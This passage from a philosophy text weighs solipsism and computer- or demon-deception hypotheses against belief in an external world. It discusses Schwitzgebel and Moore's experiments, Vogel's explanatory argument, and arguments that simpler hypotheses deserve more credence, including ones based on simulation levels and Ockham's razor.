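Suppose that a bird wags its tail in one second out of ten. Because the cloth sometimes wrinkles, each screen shows a wag with probability 0.9, independently of the other. When the bird does not wag its tail, neither shadow moves. Each shadow therefore wags in 9 per cent of seconds. Both wag in 8.1 per cent, ten times the 0.81 per cent we would expect if they were unrelated. The bird accounts for the whole correlation, because once we know that it wagged its tail, seeing one shadow move does not help us predict the other, which still has a probability of 0.9 of moving.

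These conditions concern only probabilities. *Distinguishing Causality Principles* (2012) notes that the definition does not require C to be able to affect A or B. For example, a fall in the reading of a perfectly accurate barometer could meet all four conditions for rain in two neighbouring towns, although barometers do not cause rain. C could also be a bird, a thought or an experience, so meeting the conditions cannot by itself show that anything exists outside experience.

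The principle has exceptions too. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice might both rise for centuries for unrelated reasons. Quantum physics predicts correlations between distant particles that no ordinary common cause can explain. A correlation is therefore a reason to look for a common cause, but there may not be one to find. Bradley traces the preference for common causes to the simplicity of the hypotheses that posit them.

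### Waves seen and waves heard

In 2011, Sober separated two arguments in Reichenbach's account of the cube. The first compares likelihoods and defeats the theory that the spots match by chance. The second relies on priors, and Reichenbach needs it to argue against the theory that the spots are coupled. Sober tried to strengthen the second argument by asking what happens when someone intervenes to stop one of the correlated events.

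Sober imagined sitting on a beach, where he sees waves break and hears them crash. He still hears the crashes with his eyes closed and still sees the waves with his ears blocked, so neither the sights nor the sounds cause the other, and something else must cause both. A solipsist might suggest his intention to go to the beach, which is part of his own mind. But the intention does not account for the whole correlation. Suppose that, whenever he has it, he sees a wave break in one second out of five and hears a crash in one second out of five. If the intention were the only link, he would see and hear a wave in the same second 4 per cent of the time. In fact it happens nearly 20 per cent of the time. Sober challenged the solipsist to find a better explanation within experience.

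Schwitzgebel thinks a solipsist can explain this pattern. The first experience of the beach could start a chain in which each experience causes the next. Hearing the waves now would cause him to hear them a moment later, and to see them if he has the experience of opening his eyes. If he closes his eyes and blocks his ears at the same time, his belief that he will soon see and hear the beach again could keep the chain going.

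This reply has some force because the earlier experiences already contain waves and crashes. It is less convincing when a later experience contains something the person could not have remembered or worked out from the earlier ones. Schwitzgebel and Moore designed their experiments around such cases.

### Three experiments on solipsism

Schwitzgebel and Moore test a version of solipsism in which a single stream of conscious experience is all that exists. This excludes matter, other minds, and any unconscious part of the person's own mind. Schwitzgebel was the only subject, and he carried out all three experiments in one day. He allowed himself to rely on introspection, ordinary reasoning, and his memory of what had happened since the experiments began, but not on the assumption that anything had existed the day before.

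As evidence against solipsism, he looked for signs of something that could reason or remember better than his own conscious mind. He did not count the fact that his experience often goes against his wishes. He willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a pack of cards and drew the ten of diamonds, but a solipsist need not claim to control her experience. The colours people see with their eyes closed are also unpredictable, and a solipsist can treat them as random.

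In the first experiment, a spreadsheet produced 20 numbers between 1,000 and 4,000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime. The spreadsheet then labelled them, and he checked every number by hand. His checks matched 11 of his guesses and 19 of the spreadsheet's labels. If he and the spreadsheet had been equally accurate, the probability of a gap this large would have been less than 2 per cent. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, his checks matched 13 of his guesses and 19 of the spreadsheet's labels, a gap with a probability of about 5 per cent on the same assumption. He later found that both of the spreadsheet's apparent mistakes were his own, one in long division and the other in converting a Roman numeral.

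A solipsist has to explain why the word "prime" kept appearing next to the right numbers. The numeral 1867 looks more like 1387 than like 3023, yet 1867 and 3023 are prime and 1387 is not. The Roman numerals look different from all of these. A law connecting the numerals to the labels would have to depend on whether each number was prime, which Schwitzgebel did not know when the labels appeared.

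The second experiment tested Schwitzgebel's memory. His graduate student, Moore, read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled 7 of them, and recognised 14 when they were mixed with 20 new ones. With 20 groups of three letters and a two-minute delay, he recalled 8 and recognised 18. Moore then showed him what Moore said were the original lists and explained how he had made them. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012 without its initial zeros. The letters were every other letter from the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, with one repeated group left out. Schwitzgebel checked by hand that both lists followed these rules.

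He could not compare the lists directly with what he had heard, because he had forgotten most of it. But the items he did remember were on them. If the same rules had not produced the original lists, this would have been a remarkable coincidence. Schwitzgebel and Moore put its probability at about one in a million, even allowing for a billion simple rules that Moore might have chosen from afterwards. Their formula counts matches position by position. If the seven remembered numbers could appear anywhere in the list, the same assumptions still give only about one in 2,500. It seems that something preserved the complete lists while he had forgotten more than half of each.

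To avoid this conclusion, a solipsist could say that Schwitzgebel invented the rules when Moore seemed to explain them, and that inventing them caused the earlier experience of hearing the lists. She could also say that hearing the lists caused the later experience of seeing them, with nothing in between to store the forgotten items. Schwitzgebel and Moore find backward causation desperate and causation across a gap awkward. They admit that an advertisement can bring back a memory by an equally strange association, but they assume that brain activity provides the link in that case.

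For the third experiment, Schwitzgebel played 20 games of speed chess against Moore, at about five seconds a move. He lost 17 and one ended in stalemate. If each player had been equally likely to win each of the other 19 games, the probability that Moore would win at least 17 would have been about 1 in 2,700. Schwitzgebel considered whether he had wanted to lose, but he thought he would have noticed a conscious wish to lose, and an unconscious one would refute solipsism as he had defined it. He might also have been dreaming, but he thought that dreams of chess are vague or unrealistic about the moves. If a dream did contain moves too clever for his conscious mind, something outside it must have found them.

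### What the experiments can show

If a solipsist expects each label to be no better than a guess, with an even chance of being right, the probability that all 20 are right is about one in a million. On the external-world hypothesis, a working spreadsheet makes that result nearly certain. But solipsism alone does not determine what the labels will be, so a solipsist might give some credence to a law that makes them correct.

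Suppose she thinks that such a law would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if solipsism were true. Then the probability of 20 correct labels under solipsism is slightly more than 1 in 1,000, and the results favour the external world by a factor of about 1,000 rather than a million. Testing another thousand numbers would hardly increase that factor, because the law, if it held, would guarantee correct labels. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mainly on how strange such a law is. Schwitzgebel and Moore think it is very strange, but they can't observe solipsistic worlds to count how often it occurs.

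The experiments also provide little evidence about what exists outside the stream of experience. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept that whatever exists there could be material or divine, an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel, an evil demon or a computer made of ectoplasm, as long as it can support intelligence. Berkeley's God, for example, could easily identify primes and win at chess. The results therefore give no reason to prefer materialism to idealism, or the real-world hypothesis to the hypothesis of a competent deceiver.

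Not everyone could get the same evidence, either. Moore adds in a footnote that he is less sure that Schwitzgebel exists, since in these experiments Moore was "some sort of chess-playing god". Someone who never met anything cleverer than herself, or with a better memory, could not refute solipsism in this way.

### A solipsism that predicts the same results

Solipsists can avoid the tests by claiming only that experience goes exactly as it would if there were an external world. Schwitzgebel and Moore say that such a hypothesis is defective by ordinary scientific standards, because it either predicts nothing or derives all its predictions from the hypothesis that an external world exists.

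The complaint is fair if the solipsist predicts nothing, because her hypothesis then gains little from correct labels, just as the broad vat hypothesis gained little from coherent experience. A solipsist who borrows predictions also gets no credit for their success. To work out whether her screen will show "prime", she has to ask what a computer would display, although she thinks there are no computers.

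But a hypothesis can be true even if its predictions were taken from another hypothesis. All the predictions of the moving version of Newton's theory can be taken from the version at rest, and nobody thinks this makes rest more likely. The order in which people thought of the hypotheses does not matter either. Suppose a community of solipsists had worked out all the regularities of experience, and someone later proposed that external objects caused them. The predictions of the external-world hypothesis would then come from the solipsists' work, but this would not make the hypothesis less probable.

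Solipsism alone gives little reason to expect experience to imitate an external world, and this counts against the adjusted solipsism. Adding the imitation as an assumption raises the likelihood but lowers the prior, as it did for the brain in a vat. So Schwitzgebel and Moore's charge is a fair criticism of how the solipsist would do science. To show that she is probably wrong, they must also judge that experience with nothing behind it would be unlikely to take this form. That judgement is plausible, but it concerns priors, and the experiments cannot test it.

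### Vogel's argument against a perfect copy

The hypothesis that a deceiver or a computer produces our experiences is harder to dismiss than the adjusted solipsism, because it offers a cause for the patterns in them. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel considers a version in which a computer copies the real world piece by piece. Instead of wind blowing a sheet of paper off a desk, a wind file activates a paper file, and the files produce the same experiences as the wind and the paper would. Each cause in the real-world hypothesis has a counterpart in the computer hypothesis, so the two seem to explain experience equally well.

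Vogel argued in 1990 that the real-world hypothesis explains our experiences better than the hypothesis that a computer produces them. A thing's being round already explains why it behaves like a round thing, but if something that is not round behaves that way, we need a further explanation. His example is a hyacinth beside a door. In the real world the flower has a location, while in the computer a file about the flower has some other physical property that plays the same role, such as storing three coordinates. Vogel calls this property a pseudo-location. Two flowers cannot be in the same place at the same time, which he took to be a necessary truth that needs no law of nature. But two files can store the same coordinates, so the computer hypothesis needs an extra rule to explain why the flowers never seem to overlap. That rule makes it more complicated than the real-world hypothesis.

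It is doubtful that physical objects necessarily exclude one another from the same place. Hasan (2018) notes in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* that forces between their particles might keep them apart. Carter adds that physicists had to discover which particles can share a state. The exclusion principle applies to electrons but not to photons, the particles of light. Vogel's example, the triangle inequality, is better. In ordinary geometry, one side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together, so a detour through a third town cannot shorten a journey. The numbers that represent distances in a computer need not satisfy this rule unless something ensures that they do.

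Hasan replies that a demon could avoid the difficulty by imagining a space. If the demon imagines real triangles and never makes a mistake about geometry, their sides obey the triangle inequality too. The philosopher Kevin McCain defended Vogel by pointing out that the demon did not have to imagine a space, or keep imagining the same one. Hasan finds this inadequate, because the real world did not have to contain its particular arrangement of objects, or remain so stable, either.

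Hasan's own argument concerns how things look from different positions. A coin looks circular from straight ahead and elliptical from most other angles, and the outline of a matchbox changes smoothly as someone turns it. If there are solid objects in space, one set of geometrical rules accounts for all these appearances. For example, an object of height h at distance d, seen through a window one metre from the eye, covers a height of h/d metres on the glass, so a 10-metre tree covers 20 centimetres at 50 metres and 10 centimetres at 100 metres. Hasan objects that a computer might need a separate link for every view of every object. This would be a serious disadvantage, but a programmer could use the same formula for all the views, as graphics programs do, and the computer would then need only one extra rule rather than thousands.

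In *Skepticism and Elegance* (2013), Matthew Gifford argues that Vogel's starting point ignores the gap between having a property and appearing to have it. Being round may explain why a ball rolls, but it does not explain why the ball looks or feels round. Explaining the appearance requires further facts about light, nerves and the mind, which could have been different. Gifford also argues that, if Vogel's strategy worked, it would remove doubts that we ought to keep. McCain rejects both objections in a 2016 reply, also called *Skepticism and Elegance*.

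Both hypotheses have to explain how something produces an experience of roundness, whether that thing is a round ball or a computer file. If these two explanations are equally complicated, Vogel can ignore them, and the extra rule in the computer hypothesis still counts against it. But the computer's explanation may be simpler, because a computer could stimulate the brain directly, while a ball affects the brain through light and an eye. Vogel needs to compare the whole explanations, including these parts, and it is not obvious how to count the rules in each.

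Carter has a different worry, taken from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. If we describe our experience without assuming anything about the external world, we may have only shifting colours and sounds, with too little order to support an inference to objects. If we describe it as an experience of objects that stay in separate places, there is enough order to explain, but we have already used ideas that we seem to have learned from the external world. Carter concludes that we do not know about tables by inferring them from experience, although abduction can improve our understanding of knowledge we already have. His argument is stronger against a claim about how people know things than against a comparison of hypotheses, because someone can learn the concept of a place from the world and still ask whether the world is as it seems.

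Even if Vogel is right, the real-world hypothesis needs only one fewer rule than the computer hypothesis. Van Fraassen argues that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, so believing it requires some reason to think the truth is among the explanations we have considered. Carter does not think this objection defeats Vogel's argument, partly because the computer hypothesis needs only one more rule than a good explanation and so is not a bad one. But this small difference also makes the computer hypothesis harder to dismiss.

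The extra assumptions are clearer in the hypothesis that scientists removed someone's brain and put it in a vat five minutes ago. In *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Briesen (2008) points out that this hypothesis needs everything in the ordinary account to explain experiences before the operation, plus a vat and a computer to explain those since. He argues that the additional assumptions make it less probable. His conclusion is right for people in ordinary circumstances, but only because such an operation is improbable. A longer list of assumptions is never more probable than part of the same list, but the ordinary account is not just part of the sceptic's account, because it must also include the assumption that no such operation took place. If scientists had secretly put nine out of ten people in a city into vats overnight, the longer explanation would be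 the more probable one there.

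## Whether simpler hypotheses deserve more credence

If Vogel is right, the real-world hypothesis needs one rule fewer than the hypothesis that a computer copies the world. That is a reason to give it more credence only if simpler hypotheses are more probable than complicated ones that fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers call the preference for simplicity parsimony, or Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. They disagree about what makes a hypothesis simple and about whether simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

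### What to count

A hypothesis can be simple because it involves few things, few kinds of thing, few laws or few adjustable parameters (quantities that people can set to fit the data). These counts often go together. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, gives the example of Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed a new planet, Neptune, to explain the motion of Uranus. Le Verrier could adjust the planet's mass and orbit. With 83 new planets, he would have had 166 quantities to adjust and could have fitted a far wider range of motions.

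For solipsism and the real-world hypothesis, the counts give different results:

| What one counts | Solipsism | Real-world hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Things | One stream of experience | Billions of people and far more other things |
| Kinds of thing | Experiences | Experiences and external objects |
| Laws | A law for each pattern in experience, or all the laws in the next column plus a rule that experience goes as if they held | The laws of physics and whatever laws connect brains with experience |
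| Adjustable parameters | A number for each view of a table, unless the solipsist borrows the formulas of geometry | One length that fixes how the table looks from everywhere |

Solipsism is simpler in the first two rows, and the real-world hypothesis is simpler in the last two. The philosopher David Lewis thought only the number of kinds of things matters, which would remove solipsism's advantage in the first row but not in the second. Huemer thinks the number of things matters too.

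In *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, Sober (2002) finds the same difficulty in psychology. Egoists hold that people ultimately want only their own benefit, while pluralists hold that some people also ultimately want others to do well. Egoism is simpler if we count kinds of ultimate desire but not if we count beliefs, because it has to assume that everyone who helps a stranger also believes they will benefit from helping.

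Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. The razor of silence needs no theory of simplicity. If the woman at the table says only that she has experiences, she is silent about whether there are tables. Solipsism and the real-world hypothesis both imply her claim, so it is at least as probable as either of them. A solipsist also denies that there are tables, and the rules of probability alone do not make "experiences and no tables" more probable than "experiences and tables".

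### Lorentz's ether and Einstein's space-time

Early in the twentieth century, physicists had to choose between two theories with the same predictions. Their predecessors had thought that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, and that the earth moved through this medium as it went round the sun. Experiments failed to detect the motion. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained the failure by supposing that objects moving through the ether at speed v shrink in the direction of motion by the factor

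√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Clocks slow down by the same factor. The earth's orbital speed is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so a metre rod would shrink by about five billionths of a metre. Together, these effects hide the motion from every instrument.

Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) does without the ether and absolute rest. Two observers in steady relative motion each find that the other's rods are short and clocks are slow, because lengths and times depend on the observer's motion. Lorentz developed his own theory until it gave the same predictions, and he maintained to the end of his life that the choice between the two theories was a matter of taste.

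Besides involving fewer things, Einstein's theory has an advantage in its laws. *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* traces this advantage to a property called Lorentz invariance. A law has this property if it keeps the same form when Lorentz's formulas convert one steadily moving observer's measurements into another's. Lorentz proved that the laws of electric and magnetic fields have it. To explain the failed experiments, he in effect had to assume that the laws governing matter have it too. If those laws involve forces other than electricity and magnetism, his theory gives no reason why they should have the property. In Einstein's theory all laws have it, because it belongs to the space and time in which everything happens.

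Suppose, using invented figures, that there are three other forces, and that in Lorentz's picture each had a 1 in 10 chance of having this property, independently of the others. The chance that all three have it is 1 in 1,000. Lorentz could stipulate that they do, but this would divide the prior of his theory by 1,000, just as stipulating coherent experience lowered the prior of the vat hypothesis. Einstein also assumes that every law is Lorentz invariant, but this is a single assumption, and it also covers forces that nobody has discovered yet.

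Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, doubts that virtues such as simplicity can objectively settle the choice between the two theories. He argues that evidence can, even though the theories make the same predictions. The evidence could support one of them through a broader theory, as in Laudan and Leplin's example of continental drift. General relativity includes special relativity as the case in which gravity is negligible, so the bending of starlight by the sun, which is evidence for general relativity, might indirectly support special relativity too. Acuña and Dieks conclude that empirical equivalence is an ordinary scientific problem, which epistemology does not have to solve.

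That view is reasonable for two theories that cover only part of physics. But a defender of the ether could keep extending his theory to match every later discovery. The hypothesis that a computer reproduces everything physicists will ever observe matches those discoveries from the start, so only its prior can count against it.

### Why probability must fall as complexity increases

Bradley asks how far priors that favour simplicity can help answer the sceptic. He assumes that rational priors treat possibilities roughly equally unless there is a reason not to, and offers two arguments.

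The bounded asymmetry argument, which goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, begins with the fact that there is a simplest theory but no most complex one, since it is always possible to add something. Let Cₙ be the claim that the truth has complexity n. Exactly one of these claims is true, so

P(C₁) + P(C₂) + P(C₃) + … = 1

The infinitely many levels of complexity cannot all be equally probable. If each had a probability of one in a million, the first two million would add up to 2, and probabilities cannot total more than 1. The probabilities must therefore approach zero as complexity increases.

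Huemer points out that the mathematics requires probabilities to decline only in the long run. They could rise until the third level of complexity and fall after that. Bradley rules out such a peak because favouring the third level over the second or the fourth would be arbitrary. The only non-arbitrary place for a peak is at the beginning, with the simplest theory. This argument is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about arbitrariness as well as the mathematics.

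An earlier version of the argument, from Jeffreys, gave straight lines a higher prior probability than parabolas, which have the equation y = a + bx + cx². The philosopher Karl Popper objected that a straight line is the special case in which c is 0, so "the curve is a straight line" entails "the curve has this equation" and cannot be more probable than it. Jeffreys's defenders can exclude straight lines from the parabolas, but then they have to say that c is more likely to be exactly 0 than to have any other value. Sober compares this to expecting a sharp dart, dropped on a mile-long line, to land exactly at the beginning of the line rather than anywhere else. Bradley avoids both problems because his levels exclude one another and are whole numbers.

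### Layers of simulation

Bradley applies the argument to a hierarchy of universes. At level 1 there is one universe, and nobody in it ever builds a realistic simulation. At level 2 someone does. At level 3 the inhabitants of that simulation build another inside it, and so on without limit. If two scientists in the original universe each build a simulation, the level is still 2, because Bradley counts how deeply the simulations are nested, not how many there are. Demons could form a similar hierarchy, with each demon deceived by a more powerful one.

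The argument gives level 1 the highest prior, but it does not determine how high. A simple rule that satisfies it is

P(level n) = (1 − r) × rⁿ⁻¹

where r is a number between 0 and 1. Each level is r times as probable as the one before.

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (no simulations) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Level 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| All levels above 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

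With r = 0.9, a world without simulations is the most probable single option, but its probability is only 0.1, barely higher than that of level 2. Together, the levels with simulations are nine times as probable. Bradley has this sort of result in mind when he calls the support for the real-world hypothesis small. He suggests that the difference between the first two levels is vanishingly small because there are infinitely many levels, but this does not follow, since with r = 0.1 there are still infinitely many levels and level 1 has a probability of 0.9. The argument orders the levels without fixing r, so strong support for a world without simulations requires a separate reason to think that r is small.

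These are probabilities that there are simulations. The probability that the woman at the table is in one can be lower, because she may be outside any simulations that exist. Suppose that r is 0.9 and that she has no information about which kind of person she is. If one person in a thousand would be simulated if there were simulations, her credence that she is simulated should be 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. If 999 people in a thousand would be simulated, it should be about 0.9. Bostrom's argument concerns the proportion of people who would be simulated. Bradley notes that a low prior for simulations lowers her credence that she is in one even if she accepts that most people would be simulated.

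The same reasoning can support solipsism. If each level is a number of minds, solipsism is level 1. With r = 0.9, solipsism has a prior of 0.1, and the prior probability that there are at least a million minds is 0.9⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁵⁷. If solipsism predicts the same experiences as the real-world hypothesis, no observation can offset this low prior. Someone who believes in other people could choose an r much closer to 1. If r falls short of 1 by one part in ten billion, solipsism has a prior of one in ten billion, and there are almost certainly more than a million minds. She could also count laws instead of minds. The bounded asymmetry argument does not determine which of these choices she should make.

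### Sharing probability among versions

Bradley's other argument, from numerousness, applies even if the truth is equally likely to be simple or complex. Suppose there are three versions of the simple theory and five of the complex one, and each theory's probability is divided equally among its versions. Each simple version then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and each complex version has 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/10. Complex theories tend to have more versions because each thing a theory adds could take more than one form.

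For example, Newton's laws either hold in a given universe or do not, so there are two possibilities with one universe and four with two. Suppose one universe and two universes each have a probability of 1/2, divided equally among their possibilities. Each one-universe possibility then has a probability of 1/4, and each two-universe possibility has 1/8. With 20 such yes-or-no questions about each universe, any exact description of a single universe would be about a million times as probable as any exact description of a pair.

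The probability that there are two universes is still 1/2. The million-to-one advantage applies only to exact descriptions, whereas the sceptic asks whether another universe, of any kind, might produce our experiences. The numerousness argument doesn't change the odds on that question. Bradley thinks his two arguments can work together, and that believers in the real world can add arguments from evidence, but he concludes that scepticism remains a serious alternative.

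Bradley also uses both arguments to explain why people in Reichenbach's cube should believe that one bird casts both shadows. There could be any number of things outside the cube, so one thing is more probable than two. One thing has two possible states, alive or not, while two things have four possible combinations, so each possibility for a single cause is more probable. He adds that he does not need to claim that matching shadows are especially improbable, since any other exact pair of paths is just as improbable, in the same way that any six lottery numbers are as improbable as any other six.

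This is true of exact paths, but a single bird makes matching paths far more probable than two independent birds do, so we can choose between those hypotheses without appealing to simplicity. We do need simplicity to argue against Reichenbach's positivists, who explain the match by a law instead of a bird. But if we count things outside the cube, bounded asymmetry favours the positivists, because they posit none and the single-bird hypothesis posits one. Bradley could answer that their law makes their theory more complex, but he would then have to count laws and weigh them against things.

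### Simplicity and errors of prediction

In everyday reasoning, a simpler explanation often seems better because it makes the evidence more probable. Huemer imagines that a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment. A power cut explains this better than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash, which could have happened at different times. But suppose someone leaves both on and returns six months later to find them off. A power cut would have to have begun shortly before the return, whereas the bulb and the computer could have failed at any time. Two separate failures are now the better explanation, although one power cut is still simpler.

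Even when a simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable, its prior may be lower. Sober describes two students, Al and Beth, who look out at a lake and both come to believe that there is a boat with a red sail. They may have looked at the same object or at different ones. Suppose that any object on the lake has a 1 in 10 chance of being such a boat. Each student forms the belief with probability 0.9 when looking at one and 0.01 when looking at something else. The probability that both form it is

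- 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 0.081, if they looked at the same object
- (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01)², or about 0.0098, if they looked at different objects

The likelihood ratio is about 8 in favour of a single object. If there are five objects and each student picks one at random, the prior odds of a single object are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are about 2 to 1 for it. With 20 objects, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are more than 2 to 1 against it.

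Scientists also prefer simple theories in order to avoid overfitting, which means adjusting a theory so closely to the data that it fits accidental errors as well as the real pattern. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data:

score = log L − k

Here L is the probability that the best curve in the family gives to the existing data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A two-parameter family with a log L of −20 scores −22. A six-parameter family that fits better, with a log L of −18, scores −24, so the simpler family should predict better. But the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025) describes very complex AI models that have begun to outperform simpler ones.

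Two hypotheses that give the same probability to every possible observation must predict equally well. Sober accepts that the usual justification for preferring simple theories therefore does not extend to such hypotheses, and leaves open whether simplicity has some other justification there. Avoiding overfitting is also a different aim from finding the truth. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, points out that even if God revealed the true theory, a scientist with little data might predict better with a simpler, false one, because she would have fewer quantities to estimate.

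In *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix*, Harman and Kulkarni (2003) nevertheless try to apply the appeal to prediction to empirically equivalent hypotheses. They use results from statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules chosen to fit past data will classify new cases. A class of rules is rich if, whatever the data, some rule in it is likely to fit. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain every rule that labels people "tall" if they are above some height and "not tall" otherwise. One person can get either label, but no rule in the class labels the shorter of two people "tall" and the taller "not tall", so the VC dimension is 1.

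Harman and Kulkarni prefer VC dimension to counting parameters. The class of curves y = a sin(bx) + c has only three parameters, but for almost any set of points it includes a curve with waves narrow enough to pass through them all. The class has infinite VC dimension, and a curve from such a class can fit past data perfectly without reliably predicting new cases.

They then compare an ordinary scientific hypothesis with the hypothesis that a demon makes the data look as if the scientific hypothesis were true. They suggest that the demon hypothesis belongs to the class of hypotheses of the form "the data will be as if φ were true", where φ can be any scientific hypothesis. This class has infinite VC dimension, and they see that as a reason to prefer the ordinary hypothesis, which may belong to a smaller class.

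The comparison depends on how Harman and Kulkarni choose the classes. If φ can only be a straight-line law, the demon class is as rich as the class of straight lines. If the ordinary hypothesis belongs to the class of all scientific hypotheses, its class is as rich as the demon's. They could reply that ignoring hypotheses from very rich classes is a good general policy, because people who follow it make fewer mistakes. But a scientist could choose each theory in the usual way and then add that a demon makes things look as if the theory were true. She would make the same predictions as her colleagues, and so the same number of errors.

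Their ranking cannot be a ranking of credence either. They count y = ax + b as simpler than y = 0x² + ax + b because the second equation belongs to the richer class of quadratic equations. But the two equations describe the same line, and Sober notes that logically equivalent statements must have the same probability. That straight lines form a less rich class may still be a good reason to search among them first.

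### Whether a prior for simplicity only restates the preference

Bayesians can favour simple hypotheses by giving them higher priors. Kelly objects that this doesn't justify the preference, because people could defend any other bias the same way. He compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a thermometer stuck on one reading, because someone with that preference will choose the simple answer however complex the truth is.

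He thinks that apparently neutral priors have the same bias. In Bradley's example, giving each family a probability of 1/2 makes every simple version more probable than every complex one. But one could give each of the eight versions 1/8, so that the simple versions have no advantage and the complex family has a probability of 5/8. So treating one set of possibilities equally means treating another unequally. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, likewise rejects the principle that the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable, other things being equal.

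Bradley replies that people need constraints on priors. If any priors are acceptable, so are those of Bertrand Russell's lunatic, who believes that he is a poached egg, and that is a much bigger worry than doubts about the external world. This shows that some biases must be better than others, but not that a bias towards simplicity is one of them. The bounded asymmetry argument is a more direct answer to Kelly. Nobody can treat infinitely many levels of complexity equally, so everyone has to favour some of them, and only a preference for the lower levels avoids an unexplained peak. But this preference can be very weak, as the different values of r show.

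Kelly defends the razor without using priors. He imagines a machine that releases particles at irregular intervals and will eventually stop. A scientist has to say how many it will release in total. After seeing two, she should say "two". If she says "three" instead and no third particle appears for a long time, she will eventually have to switch to "two" in case the machine has stopped. If a third then appears, she will have to switch back to "three". She avoids the unnecessary reversal if she never guesses more particles than she has seen. Kelly shows, without assuming that nature is simple, that following the razor minimises the number of reversals in the worst case.

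This is an attractive defence of simplicity in science, but it depends on observations that can force people to change their minds. If solipsism and the real-world hypothesis are empirically equivalent, no observation will ever force a believer in either one to switch to the other.

### Using a theory without believing it

Van Fraassen would accept that simple theories are useful, but not that their simplicity makes them more likely to be true. A theory can be useful even if it is false. For example, sailors who navigate by the stars find it convenient to treat the sky as a sphere turning around the earth, although they know that it is not one.

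The emerald case is a problem for this view, because anyone who reasonably expects emeralds to stay green already relies on a prior that experience has not checked. Van Fraassen can answer that people eventually discover mistakes about emeralds but never discover mistakes about solipsism. This is a good reason to be more cautious about solipsism, but a mistake is not more likely just because it is harder to discover. Still, the success of simple hypotheses about emeralds does not show that simplicity is a reliable guide to unobservable things.

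### Whether parsimony carries over to philosophy

Huemer doubts that philosophers can justify preferring simpler theories on the same grounds as scientists. He tests this on the dispute between physicalists and dualists, and finds that four justifications for parsimony in science all fail there.

- Scientists who preferred simple theories have been successful, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. But philosophers have no comparable record of success, and this argument does not explain why simplicity works.
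- Probability must fall as complexity increases without limit. But physicalism and dualism are not steps in an infinite series. They are two of four main answers to one question, along with idealism and neutral monism, the view that reality is at bottom neither mental nor physical.
- Complex theories have more versions. But three of those four answers involve one basic kind of thing and only dualism involves two, so sharing probability equally between the two groups would favour dualism. Huemer thinks the grouping is too arbitrary to support either side.
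- Simple theories fit fewer possible observations, so they gain more when the observations do fit. But a dualist can choose laws connecting brain and mind to suit any evidence, and a physicalist can choose which brain states to identify with which mental states.

Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, disputes the last point. If physicalism is true, every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. If dualism is true, a non-physical mind might move the body by intervening in the brain. Suppose half of dualism's prior probability belongs to versions in which this happens. Evidence that all physical events have physical causes would then have a probability of 1/2 on dualism and 1 on physicalism, and would favour physicalism by 2 to 1. Huemer objects that scientists have not explained everything in the brain. Bradley replies that he is asking whether such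 evidence would support physicalism, and that physical causes do appear to be sufficient.

Bradley is right that simplicity can matter in philosophy in the same way as in science. But he acknowledges that if we had already ruled out every version of dualism in which the mind intervenes, the remaining versions would predict the evidence as well as physicalism does. His reply works only where the rival theories differ about what we might observe.

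McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, adds a different reason to doubt that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. Complex scientific models do badly because they fit random noise. Philosophers mostly test their theories against intuitions, and when intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually systematic bias, which a simpler theory does not correct.

*How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice* (Lange 2022) gives the reply that comes closest to helping with equivalent hypotheses. Lange considers two students who hand in identical essays. This is much more probable if they worked together than if they worked separately. The hypothesis that they worked separately and happened to write the same words predicts the identical essays just as well as collaboration does, but Lange thinks we still have a reason to prefer collaboration. Scientists have often discovered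 that similar features of different systems have a common explanation. For example, moving a magnet past a coil produces the same current as moving the coil past the magnet, and physicists explained the two cases differently until Einstein gave them one explanation. Each such discovery is some evidence that other striking similarities also have a common explanation.

Lange uses this reasoning to compare philosophical accounts of human practices such as explanation, and only suggests that it may extend to questions about what exists. It would count against a solipsist who treats each match between her experiences as a separate coincidence. But a computer that produces all her experiences would also give those matches a common explanation, so the record of past discoveries does not favour an external world over a computer. Most of that record consists of explanations that scientists could test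 against rival ones, so it may be a poor guide to a choice that nobody can test.

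## Measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program

Which of two hypotheses is simpler can depend on whether we count things, laws or parameters, so a preference for simplicity needs one agreed measure. In 1964 the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed treating hypotheses as computer programs and measuring each program's length in bits (0s and 1s). In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter writes that Solomonoff's universal prior solves the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities. If so, it should also settle how much credence to give each of two hypotheses that predict the same experiences.

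### How Solomonoff induction works

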